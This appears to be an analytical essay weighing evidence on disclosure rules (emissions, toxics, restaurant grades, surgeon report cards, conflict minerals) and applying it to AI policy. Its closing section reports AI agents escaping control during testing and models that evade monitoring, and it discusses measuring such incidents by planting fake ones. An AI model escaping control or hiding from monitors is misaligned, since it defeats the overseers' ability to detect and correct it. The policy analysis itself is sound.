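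A United States rule required large industrial sites to report their greenhouse gas emissions, starting with those from 2010. In a 2021 working paper, Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang found that power plants covered by the rule cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7%. But companies that also owned plants outside the rule moved some of their emissions to those plants, so anyone who read only the disclosed figures would have overestimated the improvement.

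The Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known American disclosure rule, requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, starting with figures for 1987. Reported releases of the main chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. However, the rule is one of the hardest to evaluate. Researchers lack a baseline because factories had not reported comparable figures before, and they lack a good comparison group because the rule covered large manufacturers everywhere at once.

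Part of the reported fall in chemical releases may not be real. A factory that uses a listed chemical in certain ways has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If a factory cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 and its releases fall in proportion, from 2,000 pounds to about 1,900, it can stop reporting, and the public record shows a fall of 2,000 pounds instead of about 100. Bennear estimated in 2008 that such thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always match the readings.

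### Restaurant grades

For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles's restaurant grades. The county already inspected restaurants, but it decided to post the results in restaurant windows after a television report showed dirty kitchens on hidden camera. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Scores had not affected revenue before, but restaurants with an A now earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

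The study influenced research and policy. Loewenstein and colleagues called it a paradigm of successful disclosure, and *Full Disclosure* by Fung, Graham and Weil relied on it heavily. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, supporters cited the fall in illness.

Ho and colleagues accepted the finding at first and used it to plan an experiment in Seattle. They became suspicious when they calculated that even a 20% fall in hospital admissions would be hard to detect there. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered only 1995 to 1999, but Ho and colleagues used data going back to 1983 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California and peaked around 1994. The outbreak was linked to contaminated eggs, apparently mostly from one large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with stricter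 safety measures. Infections then fell across the region, while Northern California, which had largely escaped the outbreak, had no comparable fall.

As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect was almost the same as in Los Angeles, although none of these counties had changed its policy. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

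In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have reduced illness in nearby counties. This spillover seems unlikely to explain much, because infections in Orange County began falling two years before Los Angeles issued its first grade. Ho and colleagues also tested for spillovers and found none.

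The reanalysis did not dispute that scores rose or that customers responded to the grades. Scores may have risen because restaurants became cleaner in ways that rarely affect whether people fall ill, or because inspectors marked more generously. Ho analyzed more than 700,000 inspections in ten places in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable.

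How a disclosure is presented still affects customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review website Yelp, which posted the city's hygiene scores beside restaurants' listings. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

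### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined whether this would improve care or lead doctors to avoid the sickest patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% chance of dying and ten who each have a 20% chance. Her expected death rate is 3.8%. If she refuses the ten, it falls to 2%, even though her surgery is no better. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, which reduces this incentive. But a surgeon who sees a risk that the adjustment misses still gains by refusing the patient.

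Using national records of elderly patients, Dranove and colleagues found that doctors and hospitals selected which patients to treat, and that patients were better matched to hospitals. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their study doesn't show whether better adjustments or greater experience later reversed the result.

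This study is the most worrying for advocates of disclosure. The states published a real outcome in a standard form, and people cared about it, but the rule failed because surgeons could improve the figure by changing which patients it covered.

### Conflict minerals and modern slavery

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act makes listed companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. Yong Kim and Gerald Davis reported in 2016 that almost 80% of the companies they studied could not determine where their minerals came from, and only 1% could certify that their products were conflict-free.

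Violence may even have increased. In a 2018 study, Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt compared Congolese territories with different numbers of affected mines. They estimated that the law increased battles by 44% and looting by 51% in a territory with the average number. Armed groups that had lived off taxing miners may have turned to robbery when the trade collapsed. But Congo's government also banned mining in the area for six months from September 2010, and many buyers left before companies filed their first reports in 2014. The study is therefore better evidence of what a sudden loss of trade does than of what happens when people read disclosures.

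Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires large companies to publish a yearly statement about what they are doing to keep slavery out of their supply chains, but they can comply by stating that they have done nothing. The Act sets no fine for failing to publish. An independent review in 2019 cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all.

A similar Californian law seems to have worked better. Guoman She found in 2022 that companies covered by it checked their suppliers more, and that the suppliers' human rights records improved relative to those of other companies. These records include only abuses that somebody discovered, so it isn't certain how much workers' conditions changed.

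### What separates the successes from the failures

Five conditions might explain why disclosure rules had different results: a measured outcome, a standard format, independent verification, an audience able to act on the information, and a penalty. The table covers the rules with the clearest results.

| Disclosure | Result | Who checks the figures? | What can a bad figure lead to? |
|---|---|---|---|
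| Mine safety records | Injuries fell by 13% | Government inspectors write the citations | Fines, closure, lower share price |
| Drinking water reports | Health violations fell by about a third | State regulators, using suppliers' tests | Legal enforcement, public complaints |
| British greenhouse gas figures | Emissions fell by about 8% | Outside verifiers, for large plants | Higher carbon costs, pressure from investors |
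| Toxics Release Inventory | Reported releases fell by nearly half, but the real fall is uncertain | Mostly nobody, as factories estimate their own releases | Bad publicity, lower share price |
| Restaurant grades | Scores rose, with no good evidence that illness fell | Government inspectors, who may be inconsistent | Lost customers |
| Surgery report cards | Sicker patients did worse | State agencies | Lost patients and reputation |
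| British slavery statements | Many companies published nothing | Nobody | Bad publicity |

Each of the first three rules added publicity to a system that already measured companies' conduct and punished or charged them for it. For example, the mine safety agency imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011. These studies therefore support disclosure as an addition to regulation, but they provide little evidence about what disclosure can do alone.

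The five conditions have not been proven to make disclosure work. Seven cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, and water suppliers improved even though their customers could not switch to another supplier. Restaurant grades had a standard format, inspectors and customers who could easily eat elsewhere, but there is no good evidence that they reduced illness. Surgeons' report cards came close to meeting all five conditions but still did harm.

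Those two failures and the American power plants suggest another condition. It must not be easier for an organisation to improve its figure by changing what the figure covers than by changing its conduct.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Safety spending does poorly on the first condition, because compute is an input. Disclosing it is like a mine publishing its safety budget instead of its injuries. Companies also don't yet use a standard format. Larsen and Dean have proposed one, and Lifland's plan would add an auditor.

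Investors and employees might act on the figure, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't outvote its founders, and no law penalises a low share. The company could also easily raise the number by reclassifying research as safety work. The mine study suggests, however, that moving a figure from a website into documents that managers sign can affect conduct even when the figure is already public. Anthropic could test this with little effort by repeating its 6% estimate in its regular financial reports, with later figures beside it.

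System documents report more outcomes, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request in a test. But each company chooses its own tests, so a reader can't compare two models the way a diner can compare two restaurants' hygiene grades. Embedded evaluators are starting to verify some of the information. Business customers can act on results that affect their own products, though they have less reason to care about harm to strangers. California can fine a company for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but not simply because a model did badly in a test.

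Companies also have a lot of control over what these documents cover. A power company could move emissions to a plant the rule didn't cover. An AI company can keep its riskiest model for internal use, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a public report on such a model. It could also drop a test that its next model is likely to fail. A rule that covered internal models and fixed the list of tests would make it harder for AI companies to do either.

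Impact assessments are forecasts, so at first there is no outcome to measure. But many of the systems they cover make thousands of decisions a year, which reviewers can check afterwards. A benefits office could have an independent reviewer re-examine 400 randomly chosen decisions each quarter and publish the share that were wrong. If errors fell from 10% to 5%, the change would be too large to attribute to chance. Random selection matters because an office that published only the number of successful appeals could improve that figure by making it harder to appeal.

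Canada already has a standard questionnaire and some outside review, but the people affected have little power to act on the results, and a high error rate carries no automatic penalty. New York City's Local Law 144 shows the danger of letting organisations decide whether a rule covers them. Even so, impact assessments offer the best chance of a good causal study. A government could publish error rates for half of its offices a year before the rest and compare how the two groups changed.

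### Harms too rare to count

The analogy with other industries is weakest for the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers most. The mine study could detect a 13% fall in injuries because miners are injured every week. It doesn't show that disclosure prevents disasters like Upper Big Branch, because mining had only five accidents deadly enough to count as disasters between 2000 and 2014, far too few for such a comparison.

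AI offers even fewer events to count. Suppose six companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a disclosure rule cuts that to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 55% without the rule and 74% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the rule had worked, even if the rule had halved the risk. Waiting for more data is also a poor option if a single catastrophe could be irreversible.

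Near misses are more common. OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A regular count of such incidents, divided by the amount of work the agents did, would be more informative than a company's general assurance that its risks are low. But the count also depends on how closely the company monitors its agents. If 100 incidents occur each year and better monitoring catches 80 of them instead of 40, the published total doubles although the agents are no more dangerous. A company that fears bad publicity might therefore prefer not to improve its monitoring.

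An evaluator could reduce this problem by secretly planting fake incidents and publishing the share that the company caught. Readers could then estimate that a company reporting 40 incidents with a 40% detection rate had about 100, as did one reporting 80 with an 80% rate. The estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely if a model is trying to avoid detection. Even an accurate count of near misses might not closely track the chance of a catastrophe, since a company could eliminate many minor escapes and still miss a catastrophic one.
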